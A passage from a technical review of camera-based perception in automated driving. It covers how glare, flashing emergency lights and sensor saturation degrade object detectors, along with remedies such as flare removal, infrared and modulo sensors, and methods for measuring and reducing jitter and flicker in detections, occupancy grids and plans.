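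The true benefit is probably smaller than this doubling. Gray and colleagues never tested the LISA-trained detectors on clear images from their own cameras, so the gap reflects unfamiliar cameras and roads as well as glare. Some test frames also came from the same videos as training frames. Another survey, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), found that the glare is mostly in the sky, not on the signs, and that each image has only one labelled sign, so correctly detecting a second sign counts as a false positive.

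### Flashing lights and swinging scores

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied how flashing lights affect object detectors. By one count, sixteen Teslas with Autopilot engaged had crashed into parked emergency vehicles when they began. The researchers accept that distracted drivers were a primary cause, but they also looked for a technical one. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds, with emergency lights off for the first half and on for the second. They then ran four public detectors on every frame.

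With the lights off, the detectors scored the car above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and those from YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD dropped below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD scored the car 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. Footage from six other driver-assistance cameras and a phone gave similar results.

The flashing lights determined how often the detection scores rose and fell. With one blue lamp, the scores did so about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency a light sensor measured from the lamp. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 21 metres in one cycle. The number of lost detections depended on the flashing pattern and differed between two sets of lamps. Faster R-CNN still scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames with a blue set, but below 0.4 in about 20% of frames with a red and blue set. In a separate test, blue, yellow and red lamps all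 made the scores fluctuate more widely, so colour alone probably does not explain the difference between the two sets. Three standard trackers did not compensate for the lost detections.

The effect occurred mainly at night. As daylight faded, the lowest score from Faster R-CNN fell from 0.95 to 0.59. Slower shutter speeds widened the swings in the score, while the frame rate made no difference. PaniCar is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a low sun, which shines steadily in daylight. It does show that stray light can move a score across a threshold while the car stays in plain view. Sunlight flickering through a row of trees might do the same, but Feldman and colleagues did not test that.

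### Cleaning up the picture first

One remedy is to remove the flare before the image reaches the detector. Feldman and colleagues tested four published methods on YouTube night videos of emergency vehicles. One is a 2021 network by Wu and colleagues, and another comes from *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General Purpose Pipeline*. The other two were trained on *Flare7K* (2022), a collection of artificial night-time flares, and on its extension, Flare7K++. Feldman and colleagues also built their own flare-removal network and retrained the detectors on night images with artificial flashing lights. The times in the table are for an RTX 3090 graphics card.

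| Treatment | Average score, Faster R-CNN | Average score, YOLOv3 | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.50 | none |
| Wu's 2021 network | 0.59 | 0.49 | 19 ms |
| General-purpose pipeline | 0.44 | 0.50 | 167 ms |
| Flare7K network | 0.57 | 0.30 | 70 ms |
| Flare7K++ network | 0.57 | 0.51 | 70 ms |
| PaniCar clean-up alone | 0.63 | 0.48 | 5 ms |
| Retraining alone | 0.80 | 0.54 | none |
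| PaniCar clean-up and retraining | 0.81 | 0.71 | 5 ms |

All four published methods lowered the average score of Faster R-CNN, and none raised YOLOv3's by more than 0.01. They were also slow. At 30 frames a second, a system has 33 milliseconds for each frame. YOLOv3 alone takes 21 milliseconds on this card, and adding even the fastest published method brings the total to 40. A car with eight cameras has eight images to process.

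Most of Faster R-CNN's improvement came from retraining, while YOLOv3 needed both steps. Retraining alone lowered the score of a third detector, SSD, from 0.49 to 0.40. These scores measure how confident the detectors were about cars and don't account for false detections, so a network that became more confident about everything would score just as well.

Other researchers report better results from flare removal. *DFDNet* (2025) shows improved night-time detection after flare is removed, though its evidence is again a set of example pictures. It also warns that such networks can be too large for devices with limited computing power. Flare from a low sun is probably harder to remove than flare from a street lamp. *LightsOut* (2025) reports that its method fails when the whole picture is bright or when flare fills much of the frame, and a low sun easily produces both conditions. Removal can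 also erase real objects. *DeflareMamba* (2025) notes that early methods often mistook bright objects for flare, which on a road would include headlamps and traffic lights.

Another option is to train the detector on raw sensor data instead of processed images, as Tesla says it does. Ordinary detectors do not handle raw data well without changes. *ILLRAW* (2026) explains that raw values crowd into a small part of their range, whereas normal processing spreads them out in a way that helps detection. Networks therefore need an added stage that learns to rescale the readings. *RAWild* (2026) tests such a stage on driving scenes recorded with 24 bits per reading, and shows fewer missed objects in dark areas, fewer false detections in haze and tighter boxes around faint objects. *RAWDet-7* (2026) gives researchers more data for such tests by combining four raw datasets into 25,000 training images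 and 7,600 test images.

### Short-wave infrared cameras

Short-wave infrared (SWIR) has longer wavelengths than people can see, roughly 1 to 1.7 micrometres. Sunlight is weaker there than in the visible range, and fine haze scatters it less. Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2026) compared SWIR with ordinary colour images in *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions*, using RASMD, a set of about 100,000 paired driving images. They trained two detectors, YOLOv8 and RF-DETR, on 1,713 pairs and tested them on 800 more, divided equally between sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather. They labelled an object if it was visible in either image, so objects hidden by glare in the colour image counted as misses when the detector didn't find them.

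Overall, detection was as good or better on colour images than on infrared ones. RF-DETR reached an mAP of 0.44 on colour and 0.37 on infrared. Mehra and colleagues then searched the full dataset for pairs in which infrared worked better. They ran three groups of detectors on each pair, kept candidates in which infrared revealed extra objects, and checked them by eye. This left 532 pairs in four overlapping categories.

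| Condition | Recall, colour | Recall, infrared | Average precision for cars, colour | Average precision for cars, infrared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare on the windscreen | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Water drops on the windscreen | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Low contrast | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Distant vehicles | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

In this test, glare mainly caused the colour detector to miss objects. It missed two in three, but most of its detections were correct, with a precision of 0.87. Low contrast hurt the detection of people most. Average precision for people was 0.14 in colour and 0.30 in infrared.

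Mehra and colleagues chose these pairs because infrared did better in them, so the gaps in the table are larger than a driver would meet on an average day. When all three groups of detectors had to agree, colour was better in 3,649 pairs and infrared in 1,668. The table therefore shows how much infrared helps in such cases, but not how often they occur. The four weather categories do not include fog.

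Neither the colour camera nor the infrared camera was better throughout a sequence of about 200 frames through a tunnel. At the entrance, the detector found two vehicles ahead in the colour image, one of them in shadow, but only one in the infrared image. Near the exit, bright light saturated the colour image and detections from it dropped sharply, while the infrared image still showed both vehicles. Outside, the two cameras performed alike. Part of the difference inside the tunnel may be due to the particular colour camera used, and one with a higher dynamic range might have narrowed it.

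Infrared cameras would therefore supplement colour cameras, not replace them. They require extra cameras with a different sensor material, and training data that hardly exists yet. A pretrained RF-DETR scored only 0.27 on infrared images before further training. Thermal cameras, which record the heat that objects give off, are another option. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, released 4,000 pairs of colour and thermal driving images to support work on them. Neither kind of camera measures distance as lidar does.

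### Pixels that wrap round

A modulo sensor handles saturation by resetting a pixel to zero when it reaches its ceiling and then continuing to count. With a ceiling of 256, a true brightness of 300 gives a reading of 44. Software can often recover the true brightness by comparing neighbouring pixels. If two neighbours read 250 and 14, a real drop of 236 is less likely than a small rise to 270, so the software adds 256 to the second reading. This works as long as the true values of neighbouring pixels differ by less than half the range, here 128.

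Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025), in *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, simulated such a sensor with 100 images from KITTI, an older driving dataset. They multiplied the brightness by up to four, then either clipped the result, as a normal sensor would, or wrapped it. They then ran six sizes of the YOLOv10 detector on the images without retraining. The table gives the accuracy of the largest, which reached 50.2 per cent on ideal images that never saturate.

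| Brightness multiplied by | Clipped | Wrapped | Wrapped, then recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 34.3 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| 2 | 31.4 | 42.4 | 45.1 |
| 3 | 25.9 | 41.2 | 42.2 |
| 4 | 19.3 | 33.6 | 36.2 |

The benefit varied a lot between detectors. At four times the brightness, the medium-sized version did slightly better on clipped images (36.1) than on wrapped ones (35.1), and much better on clipped images than the largest version. The test used only 100 images, so these differences may be partly due to chance. *Autoregressive High-Order Finite Difference Modulo Imaging* (2025) repeats the test on KITTI with another recovery method and also reports better detection than with clipped images.

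The simulation is much milder than a low sun. Its factor of four is 12 dB, while the sun's disc is about a million times (120 dB) as bright as the road. The recovery rule fails at the edge of the disc because neighbouring pixels there differ by far more than half the range. Recovery takes about 5 milliseconds, which Contreras and colleagues compare favourably with three separate exposures of 33 milliseconds each. It would save less time over current automotive cameras with split-pixel sensors, which already get several readings from a single frame. A modulo sensor would also record veiling glare along with the scene.

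### Older benchmarks and their replacements

Early tests of glare each covered one kind of object. GLARE covered signs, and Williams lists a 2021 study that identified regions of sun glare to help detect traffic lights. Later, broader tests altered clean images by computer. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C apply 27 kinds of corruption to camera and lidar data. KITTI-C includes strong sunlight and fog, each at five levels of severity, according to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025). Researchers still use both datasets, as in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

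The follow-up to RoboBEV, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), measures how much of its clean-image score each detector keeps when the images are degraded. The score combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. On over-bright images, DETR3D kept 95% of its score and BEVFormer kept 81%. BEVFormer's lead over DETR3D fell from 0.10 on clean images to about 0.02, so a detector's score on clean images is a poor guide to its score in glare.

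These tests brighten the whole picture evenly, while real glare covers only parts of it. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) added glare and flare as a separate category, with five severity levels and matching clean video. The dataset has only ten original clips, and because it has no labelled boxes, it cannot be used to measure directly how many objects a detector misses.

According to *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), tests on damaged images have spread from detection to planning and then to closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions change what it sees next. Closed-loop testing matters because a common older method, which compares a planned path with the one a human drove, barely detects camera failure. On nuScenes, planners did only slightly worse when researchers blanked their cameras, and a small network that knew only the car's own motion matched the planners.

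*Hidden Hazards* (2026) places image damage of equal severity either over the road user in the car's path or elsewhere in the same image row. When the damage hid the road user, two of the three planners tested kept their speed or increased it, and the third slowed down. An average over whole images would not show this difference.

### What carries over to production cars

None of these experiments tested the network inside a production car, because carmakers do not publish their detectors. Feldman and colleagues say that their findings may differ from the causes of the Tesla crashes. Their Tesla footage came from a Model 3 camera, but the four detectors were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Tesla trains on video from its own cars and can search footage from millions of them for low sun, so the scores of 0.19 on GLARE and 0.33 on Mehra's glare images are not estimates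 of how FSD performs.

The results apply best to Tesla's network where pixels have saturated, because a saturated pixel gives it no more information than it gives YOLO. Results that depend on training, such as the gap between detectors on faint objects, apply least.

Score thresholds may not apply to Tesla's planner, which the company says works without an explicit list of objects. But removing the threshold does not by itself make a system drive cautiously. The planners in *Hidden Hazards* also map images to a path, and two of them did not slow down when the hazard disappeared from view.

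Feldman and colleagues sent their findings to NHTSA and the manufacturers. NHTSA replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to emergency lights in some circumstances. Tesla replied that its security bug bounty programme did not cover adversarial changes to the environment. Neither reply described how a production detector scores a car behind flashing lights.

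## Why the perceived scene jitters and flickers

In a driving system's scene representation, a parked car's estimated position can shift by a metre or more between frames, its bounding box can rotate by several degrees, and the car can disappear for one frame and return in the next. Glare makes these errors worse, but they also occur in clear daylight.

Jitter is frame-to-frame change in an object's estimated position, size, heading or speed that does not reflect a real change in the object. Flicker occurs when an object or occupied cell appears and disappears between frames while the real scene is unchanged. Drivers may notice both on the dashboard screen, though what it shows does not necessarily match what the planner receives.

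### Steadily wrong, or right on average

Jitter is different from inaccuracy. Suppose a car stays 40 metres ahead while two detectors each estimate its distance in four frames taken 0.1 seconds apart.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Average | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 43 m | 43 m | 43 m | 43 m | 43 m | 3 m |
| Detector B | 38.5 m | 41.5 m | 39 m | 41 m | 40 m | 1.25 m |

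Detector A's distance estimate is off by the same three metres in every frame, so it has no jitter. Detector B's estimate jitters, but it is right on average and closer to the true distance than A's in every frame, so B scores higher on mAP. On nuScenes, all of B's detections match at the two-metre tolerance, while A's match only at four metres. However, A gives better speed estimates. If a tracker divides the change in distance by the time between frames, A gives a relative speed of zero, which is correct. B gives 30 metres a second away from the camera, then 25 towards it, then 20 away again.

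A common measure of jitter takes an object's positions p₁, p₂ and p₃ in three successive frames and averages the size of p₃ − 2p₂ + p₁. This is zero for anything moving at constant velocity, so steady motion does not count as jitter. In the example, it is zero for A and five metres for B. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Video Diffusion Models for Hand Motion Reconstruction* (2026), which applies the measure to hand tracking, notes that a method's output can be smooth but inaccurate, or accurate but jittery. The measure does not capture flicker, because it can only be computed over unbroken runs of frames and a missing detection has no position.

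Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives*, measured flicker and jitter separately. For flicker, they counted tracks that lasted fewer than three or fewer than ten frames, and tracks that had gaps. For jitter, they measured rapid wobble in the centre and size of each box. Neither measure needs human labels, because both rely on the assumption that real objects move smoothly and do not disappear and reappear.

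Flicker often begins when an object's confidence score varies slightly around the detection threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, a car that scores 0.32, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.28 in four frames is detected in the first and third but missed in the second and fourth. Chen and colleagues filled such gaps by extrapolating the object's motion from up to five earlier boxes. They also suppressed tracks shorter than ten frames, which removes brief false detections but delays the first report of every real object. Ten frames last a third of a second at 30 frames per second and a full second at 10.

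### Why distance jitters most

As with width, an object's height H and the h pixels it covers give its distance, with f again the focal length in pixels:

Z = f · H / h.

If the network's measurement of h is off by a small amount dh, the distance changes by f · H · dh / h². Replacing h with f · H / Z gives

dZ = Z² · dh / (f · H).

This causes the squared growth described earlier. Sideways position is much less sensitive, because a shift of dx pixels in the image moves the object's estimated position sideways by only Z · dx / f metres. The table applies both formulas to a car 1.5 metres high, seen by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

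| Distance | Height in the image | Distance error per pixel | Sideways error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 100 pixels | 0.15 m | 1.5 cm |
| 30 m | 50 pixels | 0.6 m | 3 cm |
| 60 m | 25 pixels | 2.4 m | 6 cm |
| 100 m | 15 pixels | 6.7 m | 10 cm |

At 60 metres, a one-pixel error in height shifts the car's estimated position 40 times as far as a one-pixel error sideways. Networks usually locate edges to a fraction of a pixel and combine several distance cues, so real errors can be smaller. But a quarter-pixel wobble in height still changes the estimated distance by 0.6 metres. A longer lens or a finer sensor increases f, the focal length in pixels, and reduces the error in proportion, but a longer lens also narrows the view.

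Experiments confirm that distance is the weak point. In *Delving into Localization Errors for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced the outputs of a single-image detector one at a time with the true values. Before any replacement, its average precision for cars on KITTI was 11%. Correct sizes or headings raised this to only about 12%, while correct distances raised it to 38%. Correct 3D positions, which also require the right centre in the image, raised it to 79%.

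*Boosting Monocular 3D Object Detection with Object-Centric Auxiliary Depth Supervision* (Kim, Kim et al., 2022) splits position errors on KITTI into a part along the line of sight and a part across it. It compares two camera detectors, the earlier M3D-RPN and the paper's own MonoPixel, with a lidar detector, PV-RCNN.

| Detector | Sensor | Error along line of sight, under 15 m | 15–30 m | Over 30 m | Error across it, all distances |
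|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3D-RPN | camera | 0.40 m | 0.75 m | 0.89 m | 0.10 m |
| MonoPixel | camera | 0.28 m | 0.59 m | 0.85 m | 0.07 m |
| PV-RCNN | lidar | 0.08 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.07 m |

The cameras' sideways errors were close to lidar's, but their errors along the line of sight were five to six times as large. These line-of-sight errors grow more slowly with distance than the formula predicts, partly because the comparison counts only detections within two metres of the true position. M3D-RPN could find at most 94% of cars closer than 15 metres and 47% of those beyond 30 metres, so many of its worst estimates are missing from the table.

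These are errors in single frames, and only the part that changes between frames is jitter, for example when pixel noise shifts an edge or a car's outline falls differently across the pixel grid. A network that overestimates a car's size puts its distance and relative speed too high by the same proportion in every frame, but the estimates are smooth.

Some of these changing errors affect every object at once. If the car pitches by a tenth of a degree as it brakes, the whole image moves by about 1.7 pixels. Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road and the system judges a vehicle's distance by how high its tyres appear in the image. Uncorrected, the pitch would then change the estimated distance of a vehicle 60 metres away by about 4.5 metres.

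### From unsteady position to unsteady speed

The planner also needs the speed of other vehicles, which a system without radar has to work out from changes in its own images.

Suppose each position estimate has an independent random error of 0.5 metres, which at 30 metres corresponds to a height error of slightly less than one pixel. The error in the difference between two consecutive estimates is √2 times as large, about 0.7 metres. At ten frames a second, the estimates are 0.1 seconds apart, so the speed error is about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour, and a parked car could appear to be moving at that speed.

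Using more frames helps. Fitting a straight line through the positions in n frames, Δt seconds apart, gives a speed error of

(σ / Δt) · √(12 / (n · (n² − 1))),

where σ is the position error. Over ten frames this is about 0.55 metres a second. But the slope of the line describes the speed at the middle of the window, about half a second ago. If the car ahead has been braking at 4 metres per second squared throughout, its true speed is now lower than the estimate.

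| Frames used | Random speed error | Age of the estimate | Extra error if the car ahead is braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1 m/s | 0.05 s | 0.2 m/s |
| 5 | 1.6 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.8 m/s |
| 10 | 0.55 m/s | 0.45 s | 1.8 m/s |
| 20 | 0.19 m/s | 0.95 s | 3.8 m/s |

Noise hides the braking when the window is two frames long, while a twenty-frame window gives a very smooth speed estimate that is nearly 14 kilometres an hour too high. The best window for this manoeuvre lies between the two and depends on the distance. At 60 metres, the same pixel error makes the position noise four times as large, so a tracker needs a longer window and reacts later when a distant car brakes.

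Most trackers use a Kalman filter instead of a fixed window. The filter predicts an object's position from its last position and speed, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new detection. Engineers set the size of this correction by specifying how noisy they expect detections to be and how sharply objects can change speed. A small correction gives a smooth estimate that lags behind the object, while a large one lets the jitter through. Some filters increase the correction when detections keep landing on the same side of the prediction, but they need several frames to distinguish braking from a run of noise.

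A faster camera supplies more frames for the same delay, but it helps as much as the formula suggests only if errors are independent from one frame to the next. At 30 frames a second, neighbouring images are nearly identical, so the network tends to repeat its errors.

The choice of smoothing method can matter even when the detections stay the same. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) applied different forms of temporal processing to one fixed set of boxes. mAP stayed at 0.298, while errors in speed and heading changed. Estimating speed from an object's track worked worse than comparing the frames before and after, because when a track jumps to another object, the jump distorts the speed estimate. However, a car on the road would have to wait for the later frame to make that comparison. Another setting, which allowed less movement between frames, set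 the speed of some moving objects to zero.

Unsteady headings can also mislead the prediction stage. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng et al., 2024) shows a stationary vehicle whose box shakes between frames, causing the software to predict that it will merge into traffic. A planner that acted on this prediction would brake for a stationary vehicle.

### The Stability Index

Because mAP scores each frame separately, Wang and colleagues proposed the Stability Index, which compares a detector's output for the same object in two frames half a second apart. It first matches each detection to the object's hand-labelled box. It then expresses both detections relative to their labelled boxes and places them around a common reference box. This cancels out the object's real movement, leaving only the change in the detector's error.

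Four scores between 0 and 1 describe that change. Three use intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. SIl compares boxes that differ only in position, SIe boxes that differ only in size, and SIh boxes that differ only in heading. SIh drops to zero if the headings differ by 45 degrees or more. The fourth score covers confidence:

SIc = max(0, 1 − |c₁ − c₂| / range),

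where c₁ and c₂ are the two confidence scores, and the range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of all the detector's scores. Without the range, a detector could look steadier just by giving every object a score near 0.5. The index combines the four:

SI = SIc · (SIl + SIe + SIh) / 3.

Suppose a detector places a car 4.5 metres long half a metre too far forward in one frame and correctly in the next, with the right size and heading both times. The position boxes overlap for 4 metres and together cover 5, so the position score, SIl, is 0.8, while the size and heading scores, SIe and SIh, are 1. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and the confidence range is 0.8, the confidence score, SIc, is 0.75, and the index is 0.75 × 2.8 / 3 = 0.70. A detector that placed the car half a metre too far forward in both frames, with equal confidence, would score 1. If the detector misses the car in either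 frame, the index for that pair is 0.

Wang and colleagues tested eleven detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving scenes. All eleven used lidar, and one of them, TransFusion, also used cameras. The table shows the vehicle scores of four detectors, in per cent. The accuracy column is mAP weighted by how well the detector estimated headings.

| Detector | Accuracy | SI | SIc | SIl | SIe | SIh |
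|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 72.6 | 81.4 | 90.2 | 84.2 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| CenterPoint | 73.7 | 80.5 | 89.0 | 85.3 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| DSVT | 78.8 | 84.9 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 91.5 | 94.8 |
| TransFusion | 79.0 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 92.7 | 95.7 |

More accurate detectors tend to be more stable. Across the eleven detectors in the paper's vehicle results, the correlation between accuracy and stability is about 0.83, or about 0.96 without TransFusion. Some of this correlation is built in, since a missed object lowers both scores. The paper reports "no evident correlation", citing CenterPoint, which was more accurate than SECOND but had the lowest stability of all, and TransFusion, which was the most accurate but only seventh in stability. Its vehicle results do not support so strong a claim, but these exceptions are large enough to justify measuring stability separately.

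TransFusion's index was low because its confidence scores fluctuated. Its sizes and headings were the steadiest of all eleven, and its positions were nearly the steadiest. This does not fit Wang and colleagues' suggestion that it scored poorly because camera images give only indirect evidence of position. So this comparison gives little evidence about how a camera-only detector, without lidar to measure distance, would perform.

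Stability also fell with distance, even with lidar. One detector that combined 16 frames scored 95.5 for vehicles within 30 metres and 83.2 beyond 50 metres. An offline method that refined its output after the drive raised the score beyond 50 metres to 89.4. A car cannot use such a method while driving, but engineers can use it to prepare steadier training labels.

### Training a detector to be consistent

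Wang and colleagues introduced prediction consistency learning to make detectors steadier. During training, the network receives two frames from nearby moments, each randomly flipped, rotated and rescaled. The software undoes these changes, pairs the predictions for each object, and measures how each differs from its true box. An added penalty grows with the difference between the two errors. This penalty is zero if both predictions place the object half a metre too far away, but not if the first does and the second is correct. The ordinary training penalties still push both predictions towards the true boxes.

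They applied the method to CenterPoint for five further rounds of training.

| Training | Vehicle accuracy | Vehicle SI | Pedestrian accuracy | Pedestrian SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 73.73 | 80.52 | 69.50 | 68.40 |
| Further training without the penalty | 73.70 | 80.93 | 69.55 | 68.35 |
| Penalty, two altered copies of one frame | 75.57 | 85.42 | 70.18 | 71.87 |
| Penalty, frames up to 16 apart | 74.54 | 86.00 | 67.82 | 73.14 |

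The vehicle index rose from 80.52 to 86.00, with no extra computation when the detector runs. Most of the gain appeared even when both inputs were copies of the same frame, so much of the instability came from the detector's sensitivity to small changes in its input, which training can reduce. The penalty on confidence scores helped most, raising the index to 84.04 on its own.

Comparing frames further apart made pedestrian detections steadier but less accurate, possibly because a walking person's shape changes over such an interval. A second detector, DSVT, was already steadier and gained less, with its stability score rising from 84.90 to 85.81.

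Both detectors used lidar, so the method's value for cameras is an inference. It could plausibly reduce jitter caused by a network's oversensitivity to noise, but it could not recover the right distance from an ambiguous image. The network might learn to repeat the same wrong estimate, and a steady error of three metres is still serious for a car that has to stop in time.

*Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) applies the same approach to road layout. It scores the maps that networks draw from camera images as the car moves, checking whether each lane line or kerb stays present and keeps its position and shape. A wavering lane line matters when the planner uses it to decide where to steer.

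### Why occupied cells flicker

An occupancy grid turns small shifts into abrupt changes. With cells 40 centimetres wide, a distance error of 0.6 metres at 30 metres moves the back of a car by one or two cells, so some cells switch from filled to free and others from free to filled. If a surface is near the boundary between two cells, a much smaller error can move it from one to the other.

*Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also attributes flicker to sensor noise, partial occlusion, the limits of the networks and the thresholds that turn scores into labels. In one of its examples, a tree partly hides a pedestrian as the car approaches, and a network that processes each frame separately misses her in one frame and finds her in the next.

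Training data adds to the problem because occupancy labels, which researchers usually build by combining lidar scans from several moments, vary between frames. Even a network that copied these labels perfectly would flicker. *PanoBench* (2026) measured this variation after removing moving objects and correcting for the car's own motion. SurroundOcc, the steadiest of the nuScenes-based datasets it examined, had an IoU of only 74.3% between the labels of successive frames. Larger cells gave steadier labels, so some of the variation comes from dividing space into cells.

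### Reusing past frames

Networks can steady the grid by reusing features from earlier frames, but they must first align those features with the car's current position. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car moves about 7 metres in half a second, so a bollard that was 30 metres ahead is now 23 metres away. The software therefore moves the bollard's stored features 17 cells closer, calculating the shift from the car's position and heading at the two moments. This works for stationary objects such as bollards and buildings, but other moving vehicles end up in the wrong place unless the system also estimates their motion.

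Leng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occupancy Learning with Spatiotemporal Memory*, describe two common designs. One blends each new frame into the result from the previous frame. The other keeps a stack of past frames, aligns them all and combines them in one step, which takes a lot of memory. Their own system, ST-Occ, keeps a single memory in coordinates fixed to the road. For each new frame, it works through four steps:

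1. It reads the part of the memory that covers the car's current surroundings.
2. It estimates how objects have moved, so that it can look up a moving car's features where the car used to be.
3. It blends old and new features in each cell, with a weight u for the memory and 1 − u for the current frame. A small network sets u from the cell's past class scores, their uncertainty and how closely the old and new features agree.
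4. It writes the blended result back into the memory.

The weight u plays much the same role as the correction in a Kalman filter, but the network learns it separately for each cell.

Leng and colleagues measure flicker by comparing each prediction with the one stored earlier for the same place on the road. Their score, mSTCV, is the number of previously filled cells whose label has changed, including to "free", divided by the number of cells currently filled. Lower is better. The score leaves out cells that change from free to filled, so it misses half of each on-off cycle. It also counts the change when a car really drives away, so even a perfect network would not always score zero.

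ST-Occ reduced mSTCV by 29%, from 12.18% to 8.68%, compared with FB-OCC, an existing network that stacks past frames. The memory and basic blending lowered it to 9.25%, learning how far to trust the memory lowered it to 8.85%, and tracking motion accounted for the rest. These scores cover only cells visible to the cameras. Over all cells, the reduction was 24%.

ST-Occ also improved accuracy, raising mean IoU (mIoU) from 39.1% to 42.1%. This metric measures the overlap between predicted and labelled cells for each class, then averages the classes. ST-Occ was also faster than stacking frames, running at 8.7 frames a second instead of 5.4 in one comparison. Although it reduced flicker, about one filled cell in twelve still changed its label between frames.

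### Correcting flicker afterwards

Yu and colleagues built OccLinker as an add-on to an existing network, which they leave unchanged. OccLinker compares features from the current frame with those from earlier frames, and with differences between the images recorded between those frames. It then adjusts the score for each cell before the network chooses a label. It learns how frames correspond and does not use the car's measured position. It adds about 0.01 seconds of processing per frame.

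Their consistency scores are the percentage of cells that keep their label from one frame to the next, measured separately for moving and static objects. Higher scores are better, unlike with mSTCV. They tested OccLinker on the SurroundOcc network and compared it with a simple filter that averages each cell's new prediction with its past ones.

| Method | mIoU | Consistency, moving objects | Consistency, static objects |
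|---|---|---|---|
| SurroundOcc alone | 20.26 | 58.06 | 92.37 |
| Averaging, without aligning frames | 17.67 | 67.22 | 94.69 |
| Averaging, with frames aligned | 20.13 | 61.66 | 93.72 |
| OccLinker | 20.67 | 60.64 | 92.54 |

Simple averaging can make the output look steady. When the filter gave each new frame a weight of 0.15, the consistency score for moving objects rose to 89.16, but mIoU fell to 11.84. At that weight, the average lags the scene by nearly six frames, or almost three seconds at nuScenes' rate of two labelled frames a second. A van that had just pulled out would still appear at the kerb. Yu and colleagues rightly warn readers to judge consistency together with accuracy.

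Averaging without alignment smeared the scene but scored higher for consistency than averaging with alignment. This is probably because the scores compare cells at the same grid coordinates, and the grid moves with the car. When the car drives forward, each coordinate covers a new piece of road, so even a perfect network would have to change its labels.

Camera motion explains only part of why labels change between frames, but measurements of these changes should still correct for it. In drone footage, *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that 30.25% of labels changed between frames at the same pixel, and 26.24% still changed after correcting for the camera's movement.

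OccLinker was the only method in the comparison that improved both accuracy and consistency, but its mIoU was only half a point higher than the aligned filter's, and the filter was steadier. OccLinker's accuracy was highest with one earlier frame, its consistency was highest with two, and both fell with three. Its use of image differences is also a weakness at tunnel entrances and exits, where the brightness of the whole image changes at once.

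Blending across frames can steady a partly visible object as long as each frame adds some evidence. When the object is fully hidden, new frames add no evidence, so the system needs a rule for how long to keep it in the scene.

### What instability does to the plan

A planner can turn a small change in its input into a large change of course. Many end-to-end planners produce several candidate paths, score each one and follow the one with the highest score. Suppose a van is blocking the lane, and the planner gives passing it a score of 0.51 and waiting behind it a score of 0.49. If the van's estimated position shifts by half a metre, the scores may swap, and in the next frame they may swap back.

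The plan can also waver for reasons other than perception. *Not All Agents Matter* (2026) observes that frame-by-frame planners often oscillate when several responses carry similar risk. According to *Beyond Planning* (2026), conventional controllers, which turn a plan into steering and braking, assume a smooth, feasible path, but end-to-end planners produce plans that change between frames and contain sudden jumps in speed.

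*Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents MomAD, a system built on SparseDrive and designed to steady the plan itself. It compares each candidate path with the path it chose in the previous cycle, using the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point on either path lies from the nearest point on the other. Two paths that run together for 30 metres and then split by 4 metres are about 4 metres apart by this measure.

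MomAD selects the closest candidate and combines its features with those of the previous cycle's plans. It then generates a new set of paths and follows the one with the highest score, so the old plan influences the new one without determining it. Song and colleagues also added noise to the object features during training so that the planner would learn to tolerate unsteady perception. Moderate noise helped, but larger amounts increased collisions.

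Trajectory prediction consistency (TPC) measures steadiness as roughly the distance in metres between successive plans over the period that both cover, so lower is better. The evaluation also used 17 scenes selected for their turns, containing 680 test samples, because most nuScenes driving is straight ahead.

| Test | TPC, SparseDrive | TPC, MomAD | Collision rate, SparseDrive | Collision rate, MomAD |
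|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes, average over plans up to 3 s | 0.57 m | 0.54 m | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| Turns, average over plans up to 3 s | 0.79 m | 0.63 m | 0.40% | 0.32% |
| Turns, plans at 6 s | 2.90 m | 1.93 m | 2.57% | 2.31% |

MomAD made plans clearly steadier in turns, especially far ahead. The evidence on safety is weaker. The paper's summary gives a 26% cut in collisions, but the six-second results show a fall of 0.26 percentage points, which is about 10%, or roughly two of the 680 samples.

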